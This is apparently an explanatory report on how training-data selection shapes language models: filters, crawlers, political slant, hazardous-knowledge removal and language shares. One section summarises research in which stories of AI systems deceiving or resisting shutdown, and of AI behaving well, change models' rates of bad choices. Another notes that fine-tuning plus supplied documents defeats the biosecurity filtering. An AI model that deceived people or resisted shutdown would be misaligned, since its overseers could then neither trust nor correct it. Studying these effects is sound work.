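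These results seem to contradict the bird and plane pictures, where a group's own examples were nearly all that mattered. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. A trained model turns each input into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and bases its answer on that list. The model can apply what it learned from one group to another if their representations overlap, but it needs examples of both if they are far apart.

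They illustrated this with handwritten digits coloured red or green, which a model had to sort into odd and even. The model's accuracy on green digits hardly depended on how many it had trained on, because colour has nothing to do with whether a number is odd. But its accuracy on high digits dropped sharply as their share of the training data fell, because training on a 2 doesn't teach the model what an 8 looks like.

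The researchers also proved a limit on how much a group's share can matter. Take all the cases with the same right answer, and let ε be the largest difference between two groups in the probability that their representations fall in any given region. If two models share these representations and differ only in the group shares of their later training data, then

|difference in accuracy on one group| ≤ 2ε + |difference in overall accuracy|.

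If ε is 0.02 and the two models are equally accurate overall, changing the shares can alter a group's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

In real data, a group's share mattered more when its representations were further from those of other groups. For two large models that read X-rays, balancing the training data by the type of scan or the angle of the picture raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while balancing it by sex or race made little difference. Three more familiar explanations did not reliably predict which groups would benefit: that the group was rare in the original data, that the model already did badly on it, or that positive cases were unevenly spread between groups.

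This suggests that before paying for more text in some dialect, the developer of a language model could cheaply measure how far apart an existing model's representations of that dialect and the standard language are. Alloula and colleagues tested only yes-or-no tasks, including one on online comments, and left mixtures of languages and subjects to future work. They also point out that a broad grouping can hide differences. Changing the balance between white and non-white patients may make little difference to a model that still needs more data on one ethnic group. Both Alloula's and Ceccon's teams warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect disadvantaged groups. Ceccon's team recommends using scarce, carefully labelled data about such groups for testing first, because nobody would notice unequal results without it.

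### Changing a language model's politics

Most of what people ask a language model has no correct label to compare the answer with, but researchers can still change the training text and see whether the model's answers change. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested two small 2019 models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, this way. They collected six sets of text of similar size, from left-wing, centrist and right-wing news outlets and Reddit forums, and continued pretraining a copy of each model on each set. They then scored the models' responses to 62 political statements on an economic scale and a social scale, each from −10 to 10.

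Left-wing text generally moved the models left, and right-wing text moved them right. The largest shift was in RoBERTa, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, where higher numbers are more conservative, after training on left-wing Reddit forums. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64. Feng and colleagues also trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. The versions did about equally well overall but differed in how they handled hate speech against particular groups and misinformation from particular outlets, so anyone checking only the overall score would have missed the effect of the training text's politics.

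In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report six studies of how governments' control of the press affects models through their training data. They found text from China's state-coordinated media in multilingual training corpora. Continued pretraining on such text made models more favourable to the Chinese government, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a later paper on state media in training corpora. Waight and colleagues also found that commercial models speak more positively of China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Other differences between what people write in the two languages could explain that gap, but the training experiment makes state media a likely part of the cause.

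#### What survives post-training

Developers don't release models straight after pretraining, so the effects matter to users only if they survive the later stages. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the training data of three open models, one of them Olmo 3, with the models' political positions. On each of eight issues, such as migration and welfare, they scored a corpus as

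(S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of sampled documents that support a policy and O the number that oppose it. With 60 for and 20 against, the score is 0.5. They scored the models from their answers to 239 statements used by European websites that help people choose a party. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most of the models already held these positions after pretraining, and Olmo 3 largely kept them through post-training.

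This study can't establish what caused the models' positions, because nobody changed the data. The correlation is also weaker evidence about representativeness than its size suggests. Models tend to support the policies their training documents support, but the positions in the corpora were very similar on all eight issues, so there was little chance to see whether a different corpus produces a different model. Post-training may also have helped preserve the positions. Ceron and colleagues counted 1.8 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in Olmo 3's main pretraining data, and 6.3 in its first set of post-training examples.

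### Leaving out hazardous knowledge

Some developers change the training text because they want a model to be unlike the people who wrote it. The simplest case is removing dangerous knowledge. Most developers train a model on everything and then teach it to refuse certain questions, but anyone who can download the model can undo this with a little more training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried instead to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training text.

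They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For the most heavily filtered one, they removed every document that contained at least two words from a list of terms associated with biological threats. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. For another model, they ran a classifier on the final-stage documents that the word list had caught, and it judged nearly half of them harmless. Much of what the word list caught was therefore probably ordinary science.

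The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of knowledge related to biological weapons, in which they had to judge each possible answer separately. Their scores on general tests, including 53 subjects outside biology, hardly changed. They also resisted learning the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times as much training as models protected only by post-training could resist.

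Filtering leaves a large gap, however, because a filtered model can still use information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues gave one a relevant scientific abstract, it answered questions about the abstract well. A model that can search the web may therefore need little hazardous knowledge of its own. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this use of supplied text, but none of their defences worked against an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied documents.

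### Adding and removing text about AI

A language model's training data also includes a great deal of text about AI systems, much of it about systems that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. Some researchers worry that a model told to act as an AI assistant will therefore behave like these systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), using models the same size as O'Brien's.

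The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text from which they had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents described AI systems misbehaving when the stakes were high, and the other's described AI systems behaving well. The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad course of action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the questions drawn from articles, but the researchers wrote none for the questions drawn from textbooks.

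| Training text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a very large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. The evidence that stories about bad AI make models worse is weaker. A model that picked at random would make the bad choice half the time, so rates of 45% and 51% could mean that a model had no settled tendency rather than a bad one. Adding stories of misbehaviour also made no difference on the textbook questions. But removing the discussion of AI lowered the rate of bad choices on both sets of questions, so the ordinary text seems to have had some harmful influence.

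Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made the bad choice on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. Even the model trained on text about misbehaving AI did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has already learned to recognise it. If so, counting the good and bad examples in a corpus is not enough to predict how the finished model will behave.

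The timing of the text mattered too. When the researchers added the good documents only in the last 1% of pretraining, they needed about a tenth as many, and the finished model made the bad choice 15% of the time, compared with 13% when they spread the documents throughout. A table of each source's share of the corpus doesn't show this timing.

The training that produced this benefit also lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points. When the good documents were used throughout pretraining, the score on one set of easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%. The experiment was also limited in important ways. The models were small by current standards, they only had to choose between two written options, and their post-training was much simpler than what leading developers use. Choosing the right written option is also different from acting well during a long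 task with real tools.

### The conflict with the written record

Both methods work by making the corpus less like what people have written. O'Brien and colleagues removed a subject that scientists write about, and Tice and colleagues added millions of accounts of events that never happened. Making either corpus more representative, in the sense of closer to the written record, would have undone the benefit.

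The best argument for departing from the record is that it was never a guide to how a model should behave. Most of what people have written about AI systems is fiction, warnings and guesses, much of it older than the systems themselves, so a representative sample of it may still describe real systems badly. A developer who leaves this text in its natural proportions still influences the model, since the ordinary text in this experiment led to more bad choices than the filtered text did. With hazardous knowledge, the harm from one person learning how to spread a disease can outweigh the convenience to many who wanted help with virology homework.

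A faithful copy of the web is also open to manipulation by anyone who can publish in bulk. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a network of pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get them into training data, since few people read them. An exact copy of the web would give the network influence in proportion to its output. TildeOpen's developers filter out Russian state propaganda.

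The best argument against choosing data to shape a model's views is that the same technique can serve any cause. Adding text about well-behaved AI and adding articles from state media are technically the same operation, and each moves a model towards the views of whoever chose the text. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that people with bad aims could use such methods to give a model bad values. Users can hardly object to a choice they don't know about, and developers don't have to disclose the exact mixture even in the public summary the EU requires. Removing text also deprives honest users of the knowledge in it. For example, a model that has read almost nothing about deceptive AI would be of little help to someone trying to detect it.

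Adding text seems easier to defend than removing it, where adding works. A developer who adds 1% of new text shrinks every other share by only about 1% of its size and leaves every subject covered. In this experiment, adding text also improved behaviour more than removing it did. But adding text cannot replace removal when the knowledge itself is dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding false documents about biological threats and found that they gave no clear benefit beyond filtering, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the knowledge they were meant to suppress.

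A developer that used both methods could still truthfully say that its corpus covers 100 languages, but it could not claim that the corpus was free of selection by subject or that its text about AI was a fair sample of what people have written.

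## Tracing what was selected in and out

Developers select text at every stage of building a corpus, even when they don't intend to shape a model's views. Before they start, other people have already influenced what is available by choosing what to write, which sites to link to, and whether to block crawlers. If "representative" means that nothing about a document affected its chance of inclusion, checking whether a corpus is representative requires following documents through these stages to see which ones drop out.

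Researchers have audited several of the stages. Most of the best audits date from 2021 to 2024 and examined even older corpora and filters, so they are better evidence of how selection works than of what a corpus built today contains.

### Who writes online

No developer controls the first selection, which is who has a website. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers 10.3 million English-language websites that had a page describing their creator. About three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Among the individuals who named an occupation, people in the arts, design and media were the largest group. Most of the sites that the researchers could place in a country were American or British. These figures leave out people who have no website or whose site has no page about its creator.

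In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) looked at where the pages of C4 were hosted. C4 is a widely used English corpus filtered from Common Crawl's April 2019 archive. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages. India, with one of the largest English-speaking populations, hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria hosted 0.03% as many. Many Indian and Nigerian sites use American servers, so the real gap is smaller, though probably still large.

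Sites that anyone can contribute to have the same problem. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on several of them. A fairly small number of editors write most of Wikipedia, and few of them live in rural areas. In 2016, 71% of the users of the discussion site Reddit were men and 59% were between 18 and 29. Developers later used both sites as models of good writing when they built quality filters, so these imbalances also affect which text is selected from other sites.

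### Which pages a crawler reaches

Common Crawl's April 2026 archive holds about 2.19 billion pages, according to *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets*. That is a small part of the web. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) reports that Common Crawl itself says its archive is neither the entire web nor a representative sample of it.

The crawler can't visit every site, so it has to prioritize. Common Crawl (2026) explains that it uses harmonic centrality, a measure that is high for sites only a few links away from many others. A site's score is the sum of 1/d over all other sites, where d is the number of links between the two. A site that is one link from 1,000 others and two links from another 100,000 scores 1,000 + 50,000 = 51,000. A site one link further away from all of them would score about 33,800. The crawler visits high-scoring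 sites more often, so they appear in more of the monthly archives and, as Common Crawl points out, take up more of the training data.

Another rule has the opposite effect. Common Crawl's statistics page warns that highly ranked sites tend to be underrepresented, because the crawler obeys sites that refuse it and avoids overloading servers. Nobody seems to know the net effect of the two rules. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* mentioned a further rule, that the crawler uses a site's published list of its own pages only if the site is "important". The contributor wished for an independent measurement of such choices.

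None of these rules refers to a country or an opinion, but links are not neutral. *Harmony in the Australian Domain Space* (Gong, McCarthy et al., 2024) found that among the mostly rich countries of the OECD, the median harmonic centrality of a country's sites correlates with its score on a rule-of-law index. The paper didn't measure how often the crawler visits each country's sites. But if the crawler follows the ranking, a page's chance of inclusion is related to the rule of law in its author's country, which nobody at Common Crawl intended.

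The archive also truncates files above a size limit, which rose from one mebibyte to five in March 2025. The old limit would have truncated many long reports but hardly any blog posts.

### Sites that refuse, and sites that charge

A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to avoid particular pages. The file has no legal force, though the major search engines respect it. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) traced these files and the sites' terms of service back to 2016 for about 14,000 sites that had supplied text for C4 and two similar corpora.

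In mid-2023, about 1% of the corpora's tokens came from sites that refused all access to at least one of the crawlers studied, which belonged to AI companies and web archives. By April 2024, the share was 5 to 7%. Among the largest sources, it rose within a year from under 3% to between 20 and 33%, depending on the corpus. News sites changed most, and the share of news text from the largest sources that came from refusing sites rose from 3% in 2023 to nearly 45% a year later. A developer who respects refusals will therefore collect less from newspapers and forums and relatively more from shops and organisations' own websites. The remaining news will also tend to be older.

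The effect depends on who is crawling. In the largest C4 sources, sites that blocked OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, compared with 13.3% each for Anthropic and Common Crawl, and 4.1% for Meta. Longpre and colleagues think that many site owners don't know the names of the less famous crawlers. Some get the names wrong, with 4.5% of sites blocking crawlers that Anthropic doesn't recognise as its own but not the one it uses. Two developers with identical policies could end up with different corpora because one is better known.

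These figures are more than two years old. Longpre and colleagues expected sites with another 2 to 4% of all tokens to refuse by April 2025, but there is little good evidence on whether they did. In *Common Crawl, LLM Training Data, and the Domain Authority Question*, the consultant Metehan Yesilyurt writes that Common Crawl's crawler has overtaken OpenAI's as the crawler that the top 1,000 websites block most often. If that is right, the refusals now affect the many developers who have no crawler of their own.

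How much users lose is uncertain. When Longpre and colleagues had a model classify 1,000 conversations with ChatGPT, fewer than 1% were about news, although news sites held nearly 40% of the tokens in the largest C4 sources. But answering a question about a tax or a medicine can depend on facts a model learned from a newspaper. The conversations also came from a website popular with programmers.

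Some developers have responded by using only text that is free of copyright or openly licensed. *Common Corpus* (2025) lists several such collections, including KL3M, whose 1.2 trillion tokens are administrative texts and structured data, mostly from the US federal government. Using KL3M carries little copyright risk, but officials wrote most of the text. Licensing deals probably tilt a corpus towards publishers whose archives are large enough to be worth a contract, and local papers and individual bloggers are unlikely to get an offer.

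### Blocklists

Developers reject some sites by their web addresses, without checking the text. Many use UT1, a set of lists of web addresses sorted by theme. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) explains that schools usually use these lists to control what pupils can see online. The adult list had about 3.7 million entries, and other lists cover gambling and blogs.

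*FLUX* (2026), a recent set of filters, still rejects every site that appears in any UT1 category before looking at its content. Taken literally, this rule would exclude a site just for being on the list of blogs. The paper reports that this step removed only 0.26% of documents. *FLUX* also rejects a page if its address contains one word from one list or two words from a milder list. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) adds its own criteria to UT1 and acknowledges that they are so strict that the finished list includes many harmless sites. Its developers preferred this to missing harmful ones.

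Filtering with lists of forbidden words does more damage. C4's developers removed every document that contained any word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms, originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this step and found that the word list had cut it from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion.

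The obscenity filter removed any document that contained even one forbidden word. Long documents have more chances to contain one, so the filter removed them disproportionately. It removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The average document it removed had about 1,400 tokens, while the average document it kept had about 430.

Most of what the filter removed was not pornography. Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 excluded documents by vocabulary, and the largely sexual groups held 31% of them. Others concerned medicine, science, law and politics. The filter was especially likely to remove documents that mentioned a sexual orientation. When the researchers read 50 of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" documents were neither offensive nor sexual.

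Dodge's team also estimated each document's dialect with a statistical model based on tweets from different parts of the United States. The word list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic neighbourhoods, but only 6.2% of those in English associated with white ones. The exact rates are doubtful because a model trained on tweets will misclassify many web pages, but these errors are unlikely to explain a gap this wide. The team concluded that developers should stop using word lists to filter web text.

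### Quality filters

Gururangan and colleagues studied the quality filter used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. OpenAI had not published the filter, so they rebuilt it from its description. The filter is a classifier trained to distinguish random web pages from a second group of text, made up of Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended. A document's score is the estimated probability that it belongs to the second group.

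Researchers scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, whose authors are of similar age and write for similar readers. Articles from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, though each effect was modest. The average score was one percentage point higher where the share of people living in urban areas was 14 points higher, where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher, or where homes cost twice as much. But these advantages often go together. Suppose one school is in an entirely urban county and another is in a county that is 70% rural. If 60% of adults in the first school's neighbourhood have degrees, compared with 15% in the second's, and homes there cost eight times as much, these figures imply that the first school's articles would score about 10 points higher. Even so, all the measured school and neighbourhood characteristics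 together explained only 14% of the variation between newspapers.

The subject mattered far more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and those about sport 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points. The scores also had little to do with quality in the ordinary sense. Articles from unreliable news outlets scored as well as those from reliable ones. In essays for an English exam, the question the student answered predicted the filter's score much better than the examiners' marks did. In effect, the filter selects text that resembles Wikipedia, published books and the kind of article people share on Reddit.

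Lucy and colleagues compared ten filters on the websites they had collected, some for quality and some for identifying English. Whose pages got through depended on what a quality filter treated as good writing. If a developer kept only the top tenth of pages, a classifier trained on pages that Reddit users recommended would keep 43% of the pages by people who call themselves game developers. If the developer instead removed the bottom tenth, the same classifier would remove 31% of the pages by home inspectors. A classifier trained on Wikipedia would remove more pages by dental assistants and keep more by composers.

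Simple rules had uneven effects too. One well-known set, first used for a model called Gopher, removes documents that are too short, too repetitive or too short of common words such as "the". It removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but 19% of those from sites about law. It also removed 31% of pages from East Asian sites and 26% of those from Northern Europe. (Software for identifying English, which often misjudges pages from Asia, adds to that gap.)

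Some results went against what critics of filtering would expect. The filters generally removed organisations' pages more often than individuals' pages, although Lucy and colleagues had predicted that organisations, which can afford editors, would do better. One reason is that organisations run most of the sites about products and online shops, which tend to score badly. But nearly all the filters still favoured individuals when the researchers compared sites on the same topic. The researchers also found no significant link between a country's scores and its national income.

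These filters date from 2019 to 2023. Developers still train classifiers to score quality, and some, such as Olmo 3's, also use the scores to decide how often to repeat a document.

#### Duplicates and the sum of the stages

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a selection process that kept about an eighth of the original documents. Developers first discarded about half because they were not in English. Quality filtering then halved what was left, and removing duplicates, which makes a much-copied text count only once, halved it again.

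Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, but developers apply filters in sequence, so small differences compound. If five filters each keep 95% of one group's pages and 90% of another's, 77% of the first group's pages survive all five, compared with 59% of the second's. An auditor who judged each filter's 5-point difference tolerable would miss the 18-point difference that the filters produce together.

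### How much harm a small selection does

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng derives an exact formula for how selection distorts an average. The formula holds for any sample, random or not.

Suppose the population has N documents. Let R<sub>i</sub> be 1 if document *i* is in the corpus and 0 if it isn't, and let y<sub>i</sub> be the thing we want to average, for example 1 if the document mentions religion and 0 if it doesn't. Write f for the fraction of the population that is in the corpus, which is the average of R. The average of y in the corpus is

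Σ R<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub> / Σ R<sub>i</sub> = (average of R × y) / f,

where the average on the right is over the whole population. The error is this figure minus the population's average of y, so

error = (average of R × y − f × average of y) / f.

The expression in brackets is the covariance of R and y. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, multiplied by the two standard deviations. R is always 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Writing σ for the standard deviation of y gives

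error = ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ / f = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The error is the product of the *data defect correlation* (the correlation between being in the data and the quantity being estimated), a factor that shrinks as the data cover more of the population, and the variability of the quantity. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds regardless of how the documents were chosen.

To see what a given error means, compare it with a random sample. The average from a random sample of *n* items typically misses by about σ/√n. Setting this equal to the error above and solving for *n* gives the size of the random sample that would do equally well, which is approximately

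f / ((1 − f) × ρ²).

Meng applied this to the 2016 American presidential election. Suppose 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, report how they will vote, and the correlation between answering and supporting a candidate has a magnitude of 0.005. Meng estimated a correlation of about this size for Trump's supporters, who were slightly less likely to report their choice. Then (0.01/0.99)/0.005² ≈ 400, so the 2.3 million answers give an estimate about as accurate as one from 400 random answers. If the electorate is evenly divided, this correlation means that 0.95% of one side answered and 1.05% of the other. The estimate is wrong by 2.5 percentage points, but a pollster who treated the answers as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.06 points.

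Suppose a crawl holds half of all web pages, and the correlation between being in the crawl and having some feature is 0.05. Then (0.5/0.5)/0.05² = 400, so the crawl estimates how common the feature is only as accurately as a random sample of 400 pages would. If half of all pages have the feature, a correlation of 0.05 means the crawler reaches 52.5% of the pages that have it and 47.5% of those that don't. Many of the differences in the audits are larger than this gap of five percentage points.

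Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem unless the data cover nearly the whole population. If the population were a hundred times larger and *f* and ρ stayed the same, the error would not change, but the apparent margin of error would be ten times smaller. Meng calls this growing false confidence the big data paradox.

#### Vaccine surveys

Researchers usually can't measure ρ, because they would need information about the people or documents that are missing. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception, since the government counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the official count. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 answers a week overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. A Census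 Bureau survey with about 75,000 answers in each round was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses and given internet access if they had none, was off by 4 points, and its margin of error included the official figure for most of the period.

| | Fraction included | Correlation | Error | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election reports | 1% | 0.005 | 2.5 points | about 400 |
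| Crawl of half the web | 50% | 0.05 | 2.5 points | about 400 |
| Facebook vaccine survey | 0.1% | about 0.01 | 17 points | fewer than 10 |

The Facebook survey was wrong partly because it had too few people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, and its organisers did not weight by education. Bradley and colleagues conclude that this can't explain all of the error, so differences between people in the same groups who did and didn't answer must also have contributed.

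Later studies found similar errors elsewhere, and they show that careful design reduces selection but doesn't eliminate it. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, the Facebook survey's estimates in India were too high by 37 points on average, and those of a much smaller designed survey were too high by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys against a benchmark for people aged 18 to 59. The error was too large to be due to chance in 29 of them, and the median error was 9.8 points.

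#### What the formula leaves out

The formula is about shares and averages, so it applies when someone uses the corpus to measure something, such as how common an opinion is, and to some extent when a model picks up such frequencies from its training text. Meng left individual predictions, which he considered a harder problem, to a later paper. How well a model handles a kind of text depends mostly on how much of that text, and of similar text, it has seen. A model trained on half of the web would therefore be better than one trained on 400 random pages, which would hardly be enough to learn spelling.

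Even for shares, the correlation can be small when a small group has lost much of its text. The correlation is easy to calculate for a filter, unlike a survey, because the developer has both the text that was kept and the text that was removed. For example, C4's word list removed 42% of documents in African American English. These documents made up 0.07% of the final corpus, so they must have made up about 0.11% before filtering. The correlation between surviving the list and being in the dialect is about −0.04, and the error in the dialect's share is only 0.04 percentage points, which is small enough to ignore when estimating the make-up of the web. But the model lost more than two fifths of the already small amount of text from which it could have learned the dialect.

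### Whether an absence of selection can be an aim

A developer who took the standard literally could train on a random sample of a crawl. The corpus would be full of menus, error messages, advertisements and pornography, and it would still reflect every earlier selection. To undo those selections, the developer would have to collect text from people who had refused. Some selection happens for good reason. Robots.txt gives people a say in how others use their writing, and safety filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model. Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is inevitable and suggest giving up the idea of a general-purpose corpus.

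The audits still found that C4's obscenity filtering also removed medical advice and text in a dialect, which its developers had no reason to exclude. A weaker aim would be for the selection to be known, documented and unrelated to certain named features, such as dialect or region. This would rule out such removals while allowing filters that do what their makers intend.

How much a developer can learn about what was selected in and out depends on the stage of selection. It can know nearly everything about its own filters if it keeps a sample of what they removed. It can learn something about a crawler by comparing the pages the crawler reached with the links to pages it missed. A developer can learn very little from the corpus about people who never write online, and would have to rely on surveys.

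Documentation has improved in places. *FLUX* reports how many documents were rejected at each stage, which many developers don't publish. But a total of 0.26% doesn't show whose pages were rejected. Dodge and colleagues argue that documentation of a web corpus should describe the excluded text as well as the included text. They discovered the word list's effects by examining what had been excluded.

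Making selection unrelated to named features is the hardest part, even in principle. Suppose 40% of the pages in one language are spam, compared with 10% in another. Even a perfect spam filter would remove pages in the first language four times as often, so inclusion would be related to language. The fair comparison is between pages that are equally free of spam. But adjusting for such differences can hide a real problem. Filters that score writing about politics above writing about food will remove more work by people who write about food. An auditor who compares only articles on the same subject will miss this loss, even though nobody has shown that writing about food is worse.

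The developer therefore has to say which reasons for removing text are legitimate, and report how often each group's text was removed before and after adjusting for those reasons. Spam is easy to accept as a legitimate reason, but accepting informality means judging whose writing matters. Gururangan and colleagues argue that no one who builds a corpus can avoid such judgments.

The features also have to be detectable. Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of documents because they considered it infeasible, and ethically questionable, to identify the authors. A filter that passes a test for dialect and region may still select by religion, which the test did not measure. A developer's claim that its filters removed about the same share of text in each of five dialects is much weaker than a claim that no selective forces were present, but anyone with a sample of the removed text could disprove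 it if it were false.

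## Dividing the corpus among languages

Even if a filter removed the same share of text in every language, most languages would have very little left, because people publish far more in some languages than in others. A developer therefore has to decide how much of the training each language gets. It can keep the shares found on the web, or change them by repeating some text and leaving other text out.

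### Shares of pages and shares of people

*M-GATE* (2026), a test of how well models handle 30 languages, lists each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl's March 2026 archive and its number of speakers, including second-language speakers. The third column below converts the speaker counts into shares of the world's 8.3 billion people. These shares would add up to more than 100% across all languages because many people speak more than one.

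| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of people | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 18% | 41.06% |
| Chinese | 1,100 | 13% | 4.99% |
| Spanish | 560 | 7% | 4.66% |
| Arabic | 370 | 4% | 0.65% |
| Indonesian | 200 | 2% | 1.10% |
| German | 135 | 1.6% | 5.98% |
| Japanese | 125 | 1.5% | 5.72% |
| Tamil | 85 | 1.0% | 0.049% |
| Tagalog | 80 | 1.0% | 0.010% |
| Czech | 10 | 0.1% | 1.15% |
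| Basque | 0.75 | 0.009% | 0.049% |

Czech has far fewer speakers than Arabic but nearly twice as many pages. Tamil and Basque have the same share of pages, although Tamil has more than a hundred times as many speakers. Tagalog has the fewest pages per speaker, which *M-GATE* attributes to Filipinos' heavy use of English online.

The figure for English depends on what one counts. Common Crawl assigns each page only to its main language. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 36% of pages were entirely in English, 25% combined English with another language, and 37% contained no English. English therefore appeared on about 61% of pages. If one counts websites instead of pages, its share in July 2026 was 49.6%, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). Common Crawl's software recognises only 160 of the world's roughly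 7,000 languages, so the published shares leave out the rest.

### A wrong figure for Javanese

Ziems and colleagues write that mC4, a multilingual corpus that Google researchers built in 2020, has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and only 600,000 of Javanese. They cite *One Country, 700+ Languages* (Aji, Winata and colleagues, 2022), a survey of language technology in Indonesia that gives the same number for Javanese.

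The English figure is correct, but the 600,000 tokens reported for Javanese is a count of pages. *mT5* (2020), the paper that introduced the corpus, lists 600,000 pages and 300 million tokens for Javanese. Aji and colleagues made the same mistake with Sundanese, which has 300,000 pages and about 100 million tokens.

So mC4 has about 300 million tokens of Javanese, 500 times the repeated figure of 600,000. It has about 9,000 times as much English as Javanese, rather than 4.5 million times as much. The corpus still holds fewer than four tokens for each of the 84 million speakers of Javanese, compared with about 1,800 for each speaker of English. But the correction matters to a developer, because 300 million tokens are at least a start, whereas nobody could train a useful model on 600,000 alone, which is about the length of a few novels.

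### Recent open corpora

Newer corpora cover many more languages. FineWeb2, a filtered version of Common Crawl from the company Hugging Face, has text in over 1,000 languages, and version 3 of HPLT, a European project, has about 30 trillion tokens in nearly 200. Apertus, a Swiss open model released in 2025, was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. About 40% of the tokens were in languages other than English, an average of more than 3 billion per language, but a few large European and Asian languages account for most of them.

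Collections of openly licensed text are smaller. *Common Corpus* has about 2 trillion tokens and at least 10 billion in each of nine languages. Dutch falls just short, with about 8 billion. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-NL Public Corpus* that most of the Dutch text is about 140 years old, and they built a "Dutch-first" corpus partly to fill this gap.

The GPT-NL corpus has 36 billion tokens of Dutch, 48 billion of German and Danish combined, 207 billion of English and 232 billion of computer code. Dutch therefore makes up 7% of the total, or 12% excluding code. These figures don't include the licensed text that the GPT-NL model also trains on. The corpus was meant to put Dutch first, but it has almost six times as much English because its compilers could not find enough Dutch text that they were free to use.

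### Four rules for dividing a corpus

The simplest rule is to train on whatever text exists. In the three-language world, A, B and C would make up 90, 9 and 1 percent of the corpus. The developer wastes no training on repeated text and does not have to decide which languages deserve more. But the rule puts speakers of C at a disadvantage, along with anyone else whose community has published little, and it passes on the inequalities that shaped the web.

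Dividing by speakers counts each person equally and gives 50, 30 and 20 percent. Rolf and colleagues' formula for group error led to similar shares, about 44, 32 and 24 percent. Speakers of A lose because much of their text goes unused, and speakers of C gain less than their share suggests because most of that share is repeated text. It is also hard to say who counts as a speaker. Aji and colleagues list 198 million speakers of Indonesian, 84 million of Javanese and 34 million of Sundanese, which adds up to 316 million in a country of 273 million. Counting everyone who speaks a language would include many Indonesians more than once, while counting only first languages would reduce the share given to Indonesian, the national language.

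The third rule is to divide the corpus according to who is expected to use the model. Van Oort and colleagues followed it by limiting their corpus to Dutch, English, Frisian, code, and two languages close to Dutch. For a national model with a modest budget, this rule puts the training where it will do the most good. But it leaves out people the developer did not plan for, such as the many Netherlands residents who speak Turkish or Arabic at home. Large companies seem to follow a similar rule in later training. *M-GATE* ranks Korean and Arabic in its best-served group because every major laboratory invests in them, although Czech and Indonesian have more pages. Like any corpus matched to a model's users, one divided this way tends to favour the people whom earlier models served well.

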